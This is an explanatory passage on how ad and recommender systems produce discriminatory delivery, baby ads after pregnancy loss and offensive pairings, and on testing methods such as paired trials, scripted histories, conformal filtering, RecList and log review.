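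On 10 October 2025, France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des Droits, similarly ruled that the system treats Facebook users differently because of their gender, and that this is indirect sex discrimination. Global Witness had brought the case with two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The ombudsman gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the decision in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The EU also requires the largest platforms to assess risks of this kind.

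The American settlement does not cover education. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) applied the paired method to education advertisements, and Corpus and Koenecke's review reports that advertisements for predatory colleges reached Black users more often than white users. In 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, sued Meta over racial differences in the delivery of college advertisements.

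In a newer audit of Google, Corpus and Koenecke worked with a state government agency whose search advertisements offered advice and grants to people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but from April to November 2024, Google delivered the advertisements disproportionately to users it had labelled male.

Corpus and Koenecke split the budget by gender, as Imana and colleagues had done, but they also had to deal with users whose gender Google does not infer. Advertisers on Google can target users labelled male or female, but cannot target unknown users directly. Leaving them out could exclude non-binary people and people with little online history, who are more likely to be poor. In January and February 2025, a version of the split that included unknown users reduced the skew and cost less than targeting by gender alone. Meta's system leaves out impressions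 with unknown gender when it calculates variance by gender.

The agency compared delivery with the state's population and did not run a second advertisement alongside for comparison. Its advertisements appeared beside search results, so the skew could come from who searches for business advice as well as from Google's choices. Anyone trying to repair the recommender needs to know the cause, though a government agency that only wants to reach more women may not.

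### Paired trials before launch

A paired delivery trial separates those causes. The tester runs two versions that differ in one way, at the same time and with the same targeting and budget. If the audiences differ by more than chance would explain, that one difference between the versions caused it. An outside auditor has to buy advertisements on the live system, but a company could run the same trial on a small share of traffic before a wider launch.

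Each of the faults in this section calls for a different pair:

- Two job advertisements shown to one audience would have exposed the skews that Ali and colleagues and Global Witness found. A version with invisible pictures would have traced the problem to the starting model.
- One advertisement with a low budget and one with a high budget would have exposed the skew that comes from the price of reaching women.
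- One advertisement with the Variance Reduction System and one without it would have revealed the lower reach, the higher cost and the weaker correction for jobs and credit.
- One set of texts for two groups of names would have exposed the pattern in Sweeney's searches, but only after Google's weights had had time to change.

Meta could run part of this test without showing anyone an advertisement. Its engineers could have the model predict click rates for the same users on two job advertisements, then compare the averages for men and women. This would catch skew in the predictions themselves, including skew caused by pictures invisible to people, but it would miss the effect of budget, which arises only when advertisers compete.

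In a trial on live traffic, a tester needs about 400 people per advertisement to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the share of men at the usual 5% significance level. A four-point difference, like the one Ali and colleagues found with invisible pictures and their smaller audiences, needs about 2,400. Imana and colleagues got about 1,500 impressions for $20, and some people saw the advertisement more than once. With a pair of advertisements at that price, a tester would easily detect the skew for lumber jobs but could miss a four-point difference.

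Trial results also depend on which pairs the tester chooses and which characteristics the tester can measure. Ali and colleagues reported results only for men versus women and Black versus white users, and they could not say whether lumber advertisements in general reach mostly men. A trial cannot show whether a difference is unlawful or unfair. The bodybuilding and lumber advertisements both reached mostly men, but only the lumber advertisements raised a legal question.

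Google's ad texts are the hardest to test before launch. If all the texts started with equal weight, as Sweeney describes, a paired trial on the first day would have found no difference between names. The tester would have to repeat the trial after real searchers had clicked on the ads for some weeks, or run the weighting rule against simulated biased searchers, as Lal and colleagues did with their model. The simulation could show how much the rule magnifies a preference for the arrest text, but not whether real searchers have that preference.

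## Baby advertisements after pregnancy loss

An advertisement can also do harm when the recipient's life has changed since the platform gathered its data. Gillian Brockell, a video editor at The Washington Post, described this in an open letter to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and the credit-reporting company Experian. According to GeekWire (2018), she posted it on 11 December 2018, ten days after her son Sohan was stillborn.

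Brockell accepted that she had given the companies plenty of evidence of her pregnancy, including Instagram hashtags and a due date in an Amazon registry. But the baby advertisements continued after she had also left evidence that the pregnancy had gone wrong. According to her account, quoted in *Woman demands change from tech sites like Facebook, Instagram* (Kindelan, 2018), she had searched for "baby not moving", stayed off social media for three days, which was unusual for her, and then posted an announcement containing the word "stillborn", under which friends left about 200 crying emoticons.

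Hiding the advertisements didn't help. In the text that the NZ Herald republished, Brockell wrote that when bereaved parents hid an advertisement and gave the reason "It's not relevant to me", they got advertisements for nursing bras and strollers, as if the baby had arrived safely. She was guessing at the cause, but a system with a category for new parents but none for loss could easily behave this way. Experian also emailed her, asking her to "finish registering" a baby she had never begun to register.

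Rob Goldman, Facebook's vice-president for advertising, apologised and pointed to a setting that blocked parenting advertisements, though he said the setting still needed improvement. Brockell replied that she had looked for it in the days after the stillbirth and could not find it. After she changed her settings, she got an advertisement about adoption. Twitter said it was continuously improving its advertising products. Brockell mainly wanted the companies to stop the baby advertisements the way they had started them, by using what she had shared, without her having to ask.

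### Controls that did not stop the advertisements

Other women have described the same experience in interviews. *Sensemaking and Coping After Pregnancy Loss*, an American interview study from 2021, coined the term "algorithmic symbolic annihilation" for the harm women felt when algorithms treated every wanted pregnancy as if it would go as expected. *Sharing, Support-Seeking, and Managing Safety* (2025) drew on 92 people who had lost a pregnancy. They worked hard to find safe places online but still struggled to manage what algorithms showed them.

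The data often include no way to record a pregnancy loss. *Pregnancy apps and online spaces fail to support individuals grieving* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2021) reports Nazanin Andalibi's findings on 166 pregnancy-related apps. Of these, 72% did not account for loss, 18% let users report a loss but offered no support, and the remaining 10% only linked to outside sources.

The BBC's *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss* (October 2025) shows how little the controls had improved in seven years. Hayley Dawe, who had lost twins, stayed on Facebook because she had found other women in her position there. She filmed four pregnancy advertisements in just over 20 seconds of scrolling. Facebook's list of topics that users could hide included wrestling, chocolate and board games, but not pregnancy. She marked some of the advertisements as spam but was still getting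 them three weeks later.

Arturo Bejar, a former senior manager at Meta, told the BBC that the spam button "was not connected to anything" and that the company sometimes threw out reports because there were too many. He left in 2021, so this may not apply to the system Dawe used. Meta replied that its systems "aren't perfect" and encouraged people to opt out of certain categories.

Michelle Welsh, a British MP and the government's maternity adviser, wrote to Meta on 26 May 2026 asking it to meet bereaved families and make the advertisements easier to stop. Several baby-loss charities and two royal medical colleges signed the letter. Compton, in *Meta baby ads are like 'a cot in your front room'*, reports that Facebook had a "parenting" category by then but still none for pregnancy. Kathryn Lee, who lost twins in 2024, had removed keywords in her settings and used the spam button, but for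 months she kept getting advertisements for products such as IVF and birth-injury insurance. Blocking one topic wouldn't necessarily stop advertisements for either product, or Brockell's adoption advertisement.

### The O'Carroll settlement

Tanya O'Carroll, a British human rights campaigner, sued Meta in 2022 over targeted advertising, though her case did not involve a loss. In 2017 Facebook had begun showing her advertisements about babies before she had told people in her private life that she was pregnant. She argued that targeted advertising is direct marketing, which people in the UK have a right to refuse. As the BBC's *Facebook to stop targeting ads at UK woman after legal fight* reports, Meta answered that advertisers could only target groups of at least 100 people, not individuals. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, sided with O'Carroll. A Facebook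 advertising experiment reported by Indicator also helped counter a key claim by Meta about its system.

The parties settled on 21 March 2025, according to Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2025). Meta agreed to stop using O'Carroll's personal data to target advertisements at her, though it still disputed her claims. The settlement bound only the parties, so it didn't directly change anything for other users. By October, more than 10,000 people had sent Meta objections of their own.

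In September 2025 Meta announced that people in the UK could pay to remove all advertisements, for £2.99 a month on the web or £3.99 on phones (*Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in the UK*, 2025). The ICO (2025) said that this gave consumers a fair choice. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *Targeted ads in the line of fire* that such a model may end the free right to object that O'Carroll had relied on. Dawe asked why she should have to pay when the free settings were supposed to work.

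Brockell wanted companies to notice a stillbirth as readily as a pregnancy, whereas O'Carroll found it unnerving that Facebook had inferred her pregnancy at all. Turning off personalised targeting avoids both problems, but the user also loses advertisements she might have wanted.

### Why the old signal wins

The platforms' internal models are not public, so any account of the cause is an inference from how such systems generally work. The likely sequence is this:

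1. The platform logs a pregnant woman's searches, clicks and follows as signs of interest, and its model predicts a high click rate for baby products.
2. The pregnancy ends, but the log has no entry for that. A post containing "stillborn" helps only if engineers have built something that looks for it.
3. She scrolls past the baby advertisements. The log records each one as shown and not clicked, which is also what pregnant women do with most advertisements.
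4. The months of old signals outweigh the few new ones, so the model keeps predicting interest.
5. She looks for support, and some of what she reads resembles pregnancy content. Christina Inge, a technology ethics researcher quoted by Patient Safety Learning, says that a platform interprets even a second spent on an alarming pregnancy video as interest.

Ignoring a baby advertisement is weak evidence that a woman is not pregnant, because people rarely click on any advertisement. Suppose pregnant women click on 2% of baby advertisements and other women on 0.5%, and a system estimates a 99% chance that a particular woman is pregnant. Pregnant women ignore 98% of these advertisements and other women ignore 99.5%, so each ignored advertisement barely lowers the estimate. She would have to ignore about 300 in a row before it fell to 50%.

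Many systems also let old signals fade. Suppose a platform adds one point to a user's baby score for every relevant search or click, and halves the value of each point every 30 days. A woman who produces ten signals a week for 20 weeks reaches a score of about 59. If the platform shows baby advertisements to anyone above 10, and she then has a loss and produces no more signals, the advertisements continue for 77 days. If she hides ten advertisements straight away, and each hide takes off a point, they continue for 69 days. If she reads support posts and the platform counts three of them a week as pregnancy signals, her score levels off at about 18 and the advertisements never stop.

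HuffPost UK's *This Is What It's Like To Be Targeted By Baby Ads* describes a woman named Melissa who repeatedly marked baby advertisements as offensive and searched for "miscarriage" to try to stop them. The ads became less frequent after a few weeks but did not stop.

Even a lower predicted response rate may not stop baby advertisements on Facebook, because a maternity brand that bids twice as much as its rivals can still win the auction with half their predicted rate.

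The platform's records about a pregnant woman are accurate when it makes them but become wrong on the day she loses the pregnancy, whereas the records of article B on the two-article site were misleading from the start. More exploration would help only if she clicked on the other things the platform showed her.

Using only recent activity to choose advertisements addresses the problem directly. In November 2024 Meta announced "less personalized" advertisements for users in the EU. According to Fortune (2024), these rely on what someone has seen in the current session, up to two hours back, plus age, location, gender and how the person engages with advertisements. Activity from a pregnancy last month would mostly be missing from this data, though an hour on a baby-loss forum might still count. According to Weatherbed, in *Facebook and Instagram will let European users see fewer personal ads*,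 the European Commission announced a further option to limit personalised advertisements, planned for January 2026.

### Why click averages hide the harm

Suppose a million people each see one advertisement, and 1% of viewers click on ordinary advertisements. The system has classed 10,000 of these people as pregnant, and 2,500 of them have lost the pregnancy, in line with Andalibi's figure of about one in four American pregnancies ending in loss. At the click rates above, baby advertisements get about 162 clicks from the 10,000, while ordinary ones would get 100, so the baby advertisements look like a success.

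Suppose engineers fix the problem completely, so that the 2,500 people see ordinary advertisements instead. This would spare them distress and double the group's clicks from about 12 to 25. But the site gets around 10,000 clicks in total, and chance moves that number by about 100 in either direction, so an A/B test of this size would miss the increase.

Complaints don't fill the gap, because most people never make one. De Toni and colleagues found that only about 29% of Kuaishou users flagged even one video in a month, and flagging took several taps. The 15 people Liu and colleagues interviewed gave other reasons for avoiding "Not Interested" buttons. Thirteen found the options too vague, twelve could not tell whether anyone acted on their feedback, and eleven worried about permanently losing content they only wanted to hide for a while. That last worry also matters after a pregnancy loss,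 because some people become pregnant again, as Rhiannon Lawson, another of the women in the BBC's report, did after a miscarriage.

### Capping the share of unwanted items

De Toni and colleagues turned these rare flags into a filter with a mathematical guarantee, using a technique called conformal risk control. The filter works on the output of any trained recommender without retraining it:

1. Choose a cap, α, on the average share of a recommendation list that users will flag, say 1%.
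2. Set aside past records, including flags, that the recommender did not train on. This is the calibration set.
3. For each possible threshold λ, drop every item that scores below λ, rebuild the lists for the calibration set, and work out R(λ), the average share of flagged items.
4. Use the lowest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration examples. The second term is a safety margin, equivalent to adding one more user who flags the entire list. With a cap of 1% and 999 examples, the flagged share in calibration can be at most 0.90%. With 99 examples it has to be zero.

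The expected share of flagged items for a new user is guaranteed to be at most α, however bad the recommender is, because a worse one has more of its items removed. The guarantee requires that new users resemble those in the calibration set and that raising the threshold never increases the flagged share.

Filtering on the recommender's own relevance score can fail badly when the unwanted item scores highest. In the paper's example, a user has four candidate items. Item D scores 5 and is unwanted, and the other three score 1. Any threshold that removes D also removes the other three, so the only safe list is an empty one. A bereaved parent is in much the same position, because baby products have the highest predicted click rate. De Toni and colleagues allow a separate score for filtering, such as the predicted chance that the user will not flag the item, but training that score requires flags.

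The method fills gaps in the lists with videos that the user has already seen, did not flag, and watched for more than a set share of their length. It sets this minimum because a few people flag a video only on the second viewing. On Kuaishou this happened in 0.11% of repeat viewings, usually after the person had skipped the video the first time.

De Toni and colleagues tested four scoring models on data from 5,657 Kuaishou users, covering 117,695 videos and more than three million interactions. They used lists of 20 videos and averaged the results over ten runs.

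- The reduction in unwanted videos met or exceeded the target with every model.
- Removing videos without replacing them sharply lowered the quality of the ranking. Replacing them cost less, although both approaches lost some videos that users would have wanted.
- When the researchers dropped the watching condition, the replacements broke the cap.
- The two models that had learned from flags had to replace more videos than the two that had not, probably because flags were too scarce to learn from.
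- To remove all unwanted content, the method had to remove or replace the whole list.

The cap applies to an average, so it can miss a rare and severe harm. If one user in a thousand gets a list made up entirely of unwanted items and nobody else gets any, the average share is 0.1%, far below a 1% cap. De Toni and colleagues suggest calibrating a threshold for each user who has provided enough data. They also found that frequent reporters had most of the influence on the shared threshold, so the filter may remove more than necessary for everyone else.

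The replacement step is a worse problem after a pregnancy loss because the method assumes that what a person doesn't want stays the same over time. If a woman watched pram reviews to the end in May and lost the baby in June, her store of "safe" videos is full of prams. The evidence also comes only from short videos on one platform, with advertisements removed.

### Filtering with a language model

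Liu and colleagues built DiscomfortFilter, a tool that lets a person say in her own words what she doesn't want to see. It runs between the platform and the user and checks each recommendation before it appears on the screen.

The tool builds a profile of the user's tastes. Each time she clicks on an item, a language model compares it with one she was offered at the same time and ignored, generates possible reasons for her preference, and turns them into short features. The tool links these features in a graph, with arrows from those of ignored items to those of chosen items, and ranks them with PageRank, Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages. Then it shows her the profile and prompts her, in conversation, to say which parts she wants to avoid. Ten of the 15 people interviewed had said they would find it hard to state their needs unprompted.

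Her answers become written filtering rules, which she can edit and switch on or off. The language model compares every recommendation with the active rules and hides any that match. It also records what it hid and why, so she can correct it.

Rules that users control suit pregnancy loss better than a fixed list of topics. A rule could hide advertisements for baby products but still show posts from a loss support group, and a user who became pregnant again could switch it off. The platform also wouldn't have to infer a stillbirth from a user's posts.

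Liu and colleagues tested the tool for one week with 24 people on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and concluded that it helped them express their needs and filter out upsetting recommendations. In a separate offline test, the profile allowed an open-source model with 3.8 billion parameters to rival top commercial models. The Zhihu trial was too short and small to show how the tool would handle something rare, and advertisements that are mostly pictures may be harder to judge than written questions. The tool also starts working only after the user has described the problem, which Brockell would have had to do in the same days when she could not find a setting. The platform's own model would keep predicting that she wanted baby products until her visible behaviour changed that prediction.

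### Testing with scripted histories

A company could test for this fault before launch by scripting fictional users. Each script would contain months of realistic pregnancy signals, then a loss on a known date, then one kind of behaviour afterwards. Engineers would run the recommender on the script day by day, feeding it the scripted responses and letting it update as it would in live use. They would count the days from the loss until the share of baby advertisements falls to that of a matched user who was never pregnant, and stays there.

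The set should include at least one script in which the pregnancy continues, or a system could pass by never showing baby products to anyone. The table gives results for the baby score described above, with its original 30-day half-life and with a seven-day one.

| Script after 20 weeks of pregnancy signals | 30-day half-life | 7-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, then no signals | Stops after 77 days | Stops after 4 days |
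| Loss, then ten hidden advertisements at once | Stops after 69 days | Stops at once |
| Loss, then three support posts a week | Never stops | Stops after 6 days |
| Pregnancy continues, but no signals for ten days | Continues | Stops after 4 days, wrongly |

The shorter memory is much better for bereaved users and somewhat worse for a pregnant woman who takes a holiday. The test measures both the wait and the lost sales, but somebody has to decide how many lost sales a shorter wait is worth. Engineers should report the slowest scripts separately, because an average would hide a wait of months among several short ones and cannot include scripts in which the advertisements never stop.

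The same method would test a control that lets users hide a topic. A script in which the user hides the parenting topic on the day of the loss would have shown whether advertisements for IVF, adoption or birth-injury insurance still appeared. Testers would need to decide beforehand which of these count as baby advertisements.

Scripts cover only the situations their writers think of. A team that had never heard from bereaved parents might include a user who clearly announces the loss but leave out one who says nothing and joins a support group. The charities that signed Welsh's letter could help write more realistic scripts. Engineers would also have to supply competing bids, because a test without an auction can't show whether a maternity brand would outbid other advertisers. The measure also counts one kind of item at a time, so it would miss items that are harmless separately but offensive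 together.

Data from outside the platform are harder to script. One woman who replied to Brockell had miscarried at 12 weeks and had never signed up with the photo-printing company Shutterfly, but it mailed her packages on her due date and for months afterwards, encouraging her to record her baby's first year.

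## Offensive pairings and tests of a recommender's behaviour

A pram advertisement hurts only some of the people who get it, but other recommendations would offend almost anyone because of what appears beside them. In July 2003 the New York Post's website ran a story about a murder victim whose body parts were in a suitcase, and Google placed an advertisement for a luggage dealer next to it. *If You Liked the Web Page, You'll Love the Ad* (Tedeschi, 2003) explains that Google's software inferred a page's topic from its words and phrases, then searched a database of advertisers for one that fitted. By that standard the match was good, because the story and the advertisement both involved luggage.

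In January 2006, the page for a boxed set of the *Planet of the Apes* television series on Walmart's website linked to films about Martin Luther King, the actress Dorothy Dandridge, the boxer Jack Johnson and the singer Tina Turner under "similar items", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Wal-Mart 'heartsick' after website glitch* (2006). Each is an ordinary product, but pairing these films with *Planet of the Apes* repeats an old racist slur. A manager had grouped the King film with three other films on Black themes and filed the package under the very broad category of DVD boxed sets, according to The St. Louis American's *Wal-Mart apologizes for DVD gaffe*. Customers' purchases did not cause the link. Walmart learned of the pairing from reporters and shut down its whole film recommender, according to The Skanner (2006).

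In September 2017 BuzzFeed News tested the tool that suggests extra search terms to Google's advertisers. *Google Appears to Allow Racist Ad Targeting Like Facebook, Says BuzzFeed* (Darrow, 2017) reports that when BuzzFeed typed in the beginnings of racist and antisemitic complaints, the tool proposed more of them, such as searches blaming Black people for ruining neighbourhoods. BuzzFeed's advertisement appeared 17 times before Google disabled it. Google's head of advertising, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said that advertisements had not run against most of the keywords, but admitted that "we didn't catch all these offensive suggestions". The tool made these suggestions in response to prejudiced phrases, so a tester who entered only the names of ordinary products would have found nothing wrong.

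### How counting produces such pairs

Many shops decide which products to recommend together by counting. The method in *Two Is Better Than One* (2022) takes every pair of products from the same purchase session, drops pairs that shoppers bought together fewer than three times, and scores the rest by pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log( (n₁₂ × T) / (n₁ × n₂) )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times each product sold, n₁₂ is the number of times they sold together, and T is the number of sessions. The score is positive if the two products sell together more often than they would if shoppers chose them independently. The method drops pairs with a negative score.

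Suppose that in a million sessions shoppers bought bread 200,000 times, milk 250,000 times, and both 60,000 times. Chance alone would give 50,000 joint purchases, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 1.2. In the same sessions, two obscure films sold 200 and 100 copies, and ten people bought both. Chance would give 0.02 joint purchases, so the ratio is 500. A shop that ranked pairs by this score would put the films far above bread and milk because of ten shoppers. The score depends only on the four counts, so it would be the same whatever the products were, and whether those shoppers were scholars or people making a racist joke.

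Large counts don't guarantee a sensible pair either. Researchers at the online marketplace Allegro had people label 400 pairs sampled from products that customers bought together. *Beyond Co-purchase Relation* (2026) reports that 36% of the pairs went together, 16% were substitutes, and 48% were unrelated. Keeping only pairs from the same department but different categories raised the share that went together to 61%, but 35% were still unrelated.

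Recommendations based on purchase counts can also group dangerous items. In 2017 Britain's Channel 4 News found that Amazon's "Frequently bought together" feature grouped items that could make a bomb, and Amazon said it was reviewing its site, according to Fortune's *Amazon Reviewing Its Site After Being Found to Suggest Bomb-Making Ingredients* (2017). Techdirt's *British News Channel Touts Amazon Bomb Materials Moral Panic* responded that the buyers were hobbyists and school laboratories. They probably were, but a purchase log doesn't record why people bought the items, so the counts would look the same either way.

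More data would not remove these pairs, since the records behind them are accurate. Displaying a pair can strengthen it. Some shoppers will buy both items because the site put them together, and their purchases raise n₁₂ in the next count.

### Apple's controversial pairs

The oldest remedy for offensive pairings is a list of forbidden combinations. *Session-based Complementary Fashion Recommendations* (2019) describes a shop whose "Fashion Librarian" kept a list of category pairs that should not go together, such as sports shoes with sandals. Such a list is manageable for clothes, but a general retailer with 1,000 categories would have about 500,000 pairs to consider, and the list still couldn't block a particular pairing of two books from the same category.

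In *Identifying Controversial Pairs in Item-to-Item Recommendations*, Shen, Oliveira and colleagues at Apple look for pairs of items that are relevant to each other but whose relationship may confuse or upset people. Their example is a book about a sports team, recommended to someone reading about that team's biggest rival. An ordinary relevance score would be high for this pair because the books cover the same sport and share much of their vocabulary.

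Shen and colleagues train a classifier on pairs labelled by human raters. Random pairs would waste the raters' time. If one in 1,000 were controversial, a rater would read about 1,000 to find one. The researchers therefore use active learning, in which the model's predictions help determine which pairs are labelled. In a typical version, engineers train a first model on a small labelled set, run it over many unlabelled pairs, send raters the pairs with the least certain predictions, and train again on the larger set. Shen and colleagues draw their hard examples from across the sensitive categories so that one kind of controversy does not dominate.

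In offline experiments, the classifier filtered out problematic pairs while maintaining recommendation quality. Such experiments measure agreement with raters, so they do not show how shoppers respond to the filtered lists.

The number of harmless pairs a filter like this removes for each bad one depends on how rare the bad pairs are. Suppose it catches 90% of controversial pairs and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 recommended pairs, 100 of them controversial, it would remove 90 bad pairs and 999 harmless ones. A shop can probably accept that, since it has other items to fill the gaps, but ten bad pairs would still get through. A filter that uses only the pair also makes the same decision for every reader. It would withhold the rival team's book from a sports historian, and it could not prevent a pram from being recommended to a bereaved parent.

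### RecList

Filters work on single pairs. In *Beyond NDCG*, Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues (2022) present RecList, a free software package for checking the recommender as a whole. (NDCG is a standard accuracy score that gives more credit for putting the right items near the top.) RecList runs behavioural tests, which feed a recommender chosen inputs and compare its outputs with what a sensible system would do. The tests don't require access to the model's code, so they also work on services that companies rent.

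RecList's tests cover three areas. Tests of expected relations check whether recommendations follow rules implied by the task. Someone buying a television may want a cable, but someone buying a cable rarely wants a television, so a test can use prices to check that the system suggests the cable to the television buyer and not the reverse. Slice tests measure accuracy separately for particular products or users, such as one brand or rarely viewed items. The "being less wrong" tests measure how bad the mistakes are. If the right answer was *When Harry Met Sally*, *You've Got Mail* is a reasonable mistake and *Terminator* is not, but a hit-or-miss score counts both as misses.

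Chia and colleagues tried the package on three systems that suggest products to add to a shopping cart. They trained the systems on a million product interactions from a sportswear shop and tested them on 2,500 later ones. One system was prod2vec, a known method that places products near each other if shoppers view them in similar sessions. The other two were commercial recommendation services, one from Google and one that the paper does not name.

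| Measure | prod2vec | Google | Unnamed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right product among the top ten | 19.7% | 19.9% | 9.4% |
| Share of the catalogue recommended | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Average distance in the product tree from the cart item | 1.13 | 1.59 | 1.91 |

On the first measure, prod2vec and Google were practically tied, but prod2vec was 40% better on rarely viewed products and Google was 200% better on the most viewed. prod2vec's particularly good results on Asics products made up for a slightly lower result on Nike, which would matter to a shop running a Nike campaign but doesn't show in the overall score. When prod2vec missed, it often suggested something from the same category as the item already in the cart, whereas Google's misses were about as far from the cart item as the right answers were.

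Distance in the product tree needs careful interpretation. Chia and colleagues treat a longer distance as better for cart recommendations because the suggestions are more varied, but the service with the worst hit rate scores best on this measure, and random suggestions would also score well. The researchers did not intend to rank the services, because legal and financial limits ruled out a perfect comparison.

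The "being less wrong" test has a more serious weakness when applied to offensive pairs. RecList measures the distance between products with prod2vec, which learns from the products that appear together in shopping sessions. If ten people bought *Planet of the Apes* with a film about Martin Luther King Jr., prod2vec may place the two close together, and the test would count the pairing as a near miss. Testers can replace the distance measure, and for offensive pairs they should use one based on human ratings or on a model trained on text about the products.

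### What EvalRS added

*EvalRS* (Tagliabue, Attanasio and colleagues, 2022) turned the package into a public contest on music data from Last.fm, with 119,555 users and about 38 million listening events. Entrants trained a model on each user's history with one song removed, then had it guess the missing song. Besides accuracy, the contest scored the models on slices of the data by gender, country, length of history, and the popularity of the artist and the song.

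Each slice score is the average gap between the slices' miss rates and the overall miss rate, with a minus sign in front so that higher is better. The miss rate is the share of predictions that leave out the right song. A model that misses 80% of the time for every group gets zero, the best possible score. One that misses 60% of the time for men and 64% for women scores lower, although it serves both groups better. The slice scores are therefore meaningful only alongside the overall accuracy.

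EvalRS also describes tests that alter the input. The tester swaps one band in a user's history for a similar one, such as Metallica for Pantera, and measures how much the recommendations change. A large change suggests that the model depends on incidental details of that history. The contest itself scored two behavioural tests, a version of "being less wrong" and a measure of variety. Every entrant also had to contribute at least one new test, which is an easy way to collect ideas that the organisers had not had.

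The final ranking combined all the scores into one number, with weights that the organisers adjusted for difficulty. A single number helps a contest pick a winner, but a company deciding whether to launch should not let good accuracy offset a racist pairing. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), which is about testing AI agents, suggests a better rule for releases. It allows no failures on fixed requirements and no significant decline on anything else, and it reports the results side by side without a combined score.

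### Three tests for a news recommender

A news site could apply that rule with one test of each kind. The thresholds below are judgements, and a site with different readers might choose others.

1. Slice test. Take records from randomly chosen displays and sort the readers into those with no history, those with up to 20 articles and those with more. For each group, calculate how often the clicked article was missing from the new recommender's top five. The recommender passes if no group's miss rate is more than five percentage points above the overall rate, and the overall rate is no worse than the current system's. With 1,000 clicks in each group, the standard error of a miss rate is at most about 1.6 points, so luck is an unlikely cause of a five-point gap.
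2. Expected relation. Collect 1,000 reports of deaths, disasters and violent crimes, and match each with a harmless article that uses similar words, such as a packing guide for the suitcase murder. Let the recommender fill every advertising and "related story" space, and have people rate the results. The recommender passes if raters find no seriously offensive pairing beside the 1,000 reports and the harmless articles keep at least 90% of their usual relevant advertisements. Without the second condition, a system could pass by never advertising luggage.
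3. Disturbed input. Copy the histories of 5,000 readers, each with at least 50 articles, and add one click on a report of a violent death. Compare the next 20 recommendations with and without that click. The recommender passes if, for at least 95% of readers, the click adds no more than one violent story.

One test changes a single click and holds everything else fixed. The paired advertisement trials on Facebook follow the same logic, and the scripted histories of pregnancy loss apply it over months. The test is meant to catch the problem one person described to Liu and colleagues, in which a single search made out of curiosity skewed later recommendations.

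If a tester finds no offensive pairings on 1,000 independently sampled pages, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 for every million views of such pages. In general, when a tester sees no failures in n independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, the site would have to check about 300,000 pages. That is too many for people to check, so the site would need an automatic classifier, which would make errors of its own.

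The test also has to cover exploration, when the recommender picks items at random. Even with an excellent model, it may pick the luggage advertisement this way, and a tester who looks only at the model's top choices would miss the pairing. It is safer to check every item that exploration can pick against each kind of page. Because the model keeps learning after launch, the site should also keep the ban on offensive pairings as a permanent filter on live pages and repeat the slower tests.

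### Where the test cases come from

Evan Estola, then the lead machine learning engineer at the event-organising site Meetup, proposed building deliberately diverse test data. The summary of *When Recommendations Systems Go Bad* (Estola, 2016) lists this as one of three technical remedies, along with using simple, interpretable models and keeping some kinds of data in separate models. An ordinary test set is a slice of the log, so it contains mostly the people and items that the old system served. A deliberately diverse one can include rare names, small groups and unpleasant news in whatever numbers the tester needs. But in an interview with the conference organiser MLconf, Estola said that people must still decide which features a model may not use, and pointed out that a name can stand in for race or gender.

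PPC Land's *Microsoft lets advertisers block ads next to 1,000 page titles* describes fifteen categories of sensitive page that Microsoft uses for placing advertisements, eight applied by default and seven optional. Testers could draw their tragedy reports from the optional categories, which include crime and outbreaks of disease. The crime category also includes educational and scientific writing about crime, so a site that blocked everything in it would lose many harmless pages.

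*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* provides labels for films and fiction, written by the audience. One dataset combines about 23 million film ratings with warnings from *Does the Dog Die?*, a website where people vote on whether a film contains any of 137 upsetting things. This dataset covers 32,604 films and counts a warning as present if at least 75% of voters agree. The other combines 306,111 works of fan fiction with 36 kinds of warning and about 46 million public "likes".

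The paper also defines warning amplification, which a tester could use as a threshold. For one user and one warning, it is the warning's share of the top recommendations divided by its share of the user's history, minus one. If 10% of the films someone has watched are gory and 3 of 20 recommended films are, amplification is 15/10 − 1, or 50%. The measure works poorly for the users who most need it, those who have never watched a gory film. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula counts one gory film in their history. One gory film among 20 recommendations, after a history of 100 films, then gives an amplification of about 400%. Counting the recommended gory films would be simpler for a user who wants none.

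Average ratings are a poor guide to whether a topic upsets some people. Gory films scored 0.15 points lower than others on a five-point scale, but films with alcohol abuse scored 0.06 higher, and pornographic works on the fan-fiction site got more likes than other works. A recommender trained on ratings therefore won't necessarily learn to avoid a topic that upsets some people.

The labels also have large gaps, since nobody had voted on about 79% of the combinations of film and warning. A test that treated those as safe would undercount the unsafe ones. Each warning applies to a single item, so the labels can't identify offensive pairings. *Planet of the Apes* and a documentary about Martin Luther King Jr. could each pass every check and still be offensive when a shop puts them together.

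### Reading the logs after launch

Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky (2026), in *AURA*, describe a system at Disney that looks for failures in live records, using language models that read sessions from two streaming platforms. It works in stages:

1. A cheap model reads each session and marks it good or bad, with a reason.
2. Models sort the bad sessions into categories of failure and merge duplicates.
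3. A stronger model reads a sample from each of the larger categories and proposes a cause. Safety categories get this treatment however rare they are.
4. Another agent checks the findings against the sampled sessions, and a last stage drafts changes to the recommender's code for engineers to accept or reject.

The first stage marked 18,901 of 96,801 sessions as bad on a family platform and 4,154 of 101,594 on a general one. Kim and colleagues warn against comparing the rates, because the judging models' instructions differed between the platforms. The most common fault on both was recommending genres that the viewer did not like. Suggestions unsuitable for the viewer's age accounted for only 2.8% of the bad sessions on the family platform and 1.8% on the general one, so a rule that kept only categories above 5% would have discarded this category. The system's "severity" rating also depends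 on how many sessions a fault affects, so the system rated the age problem on the general platform as low.

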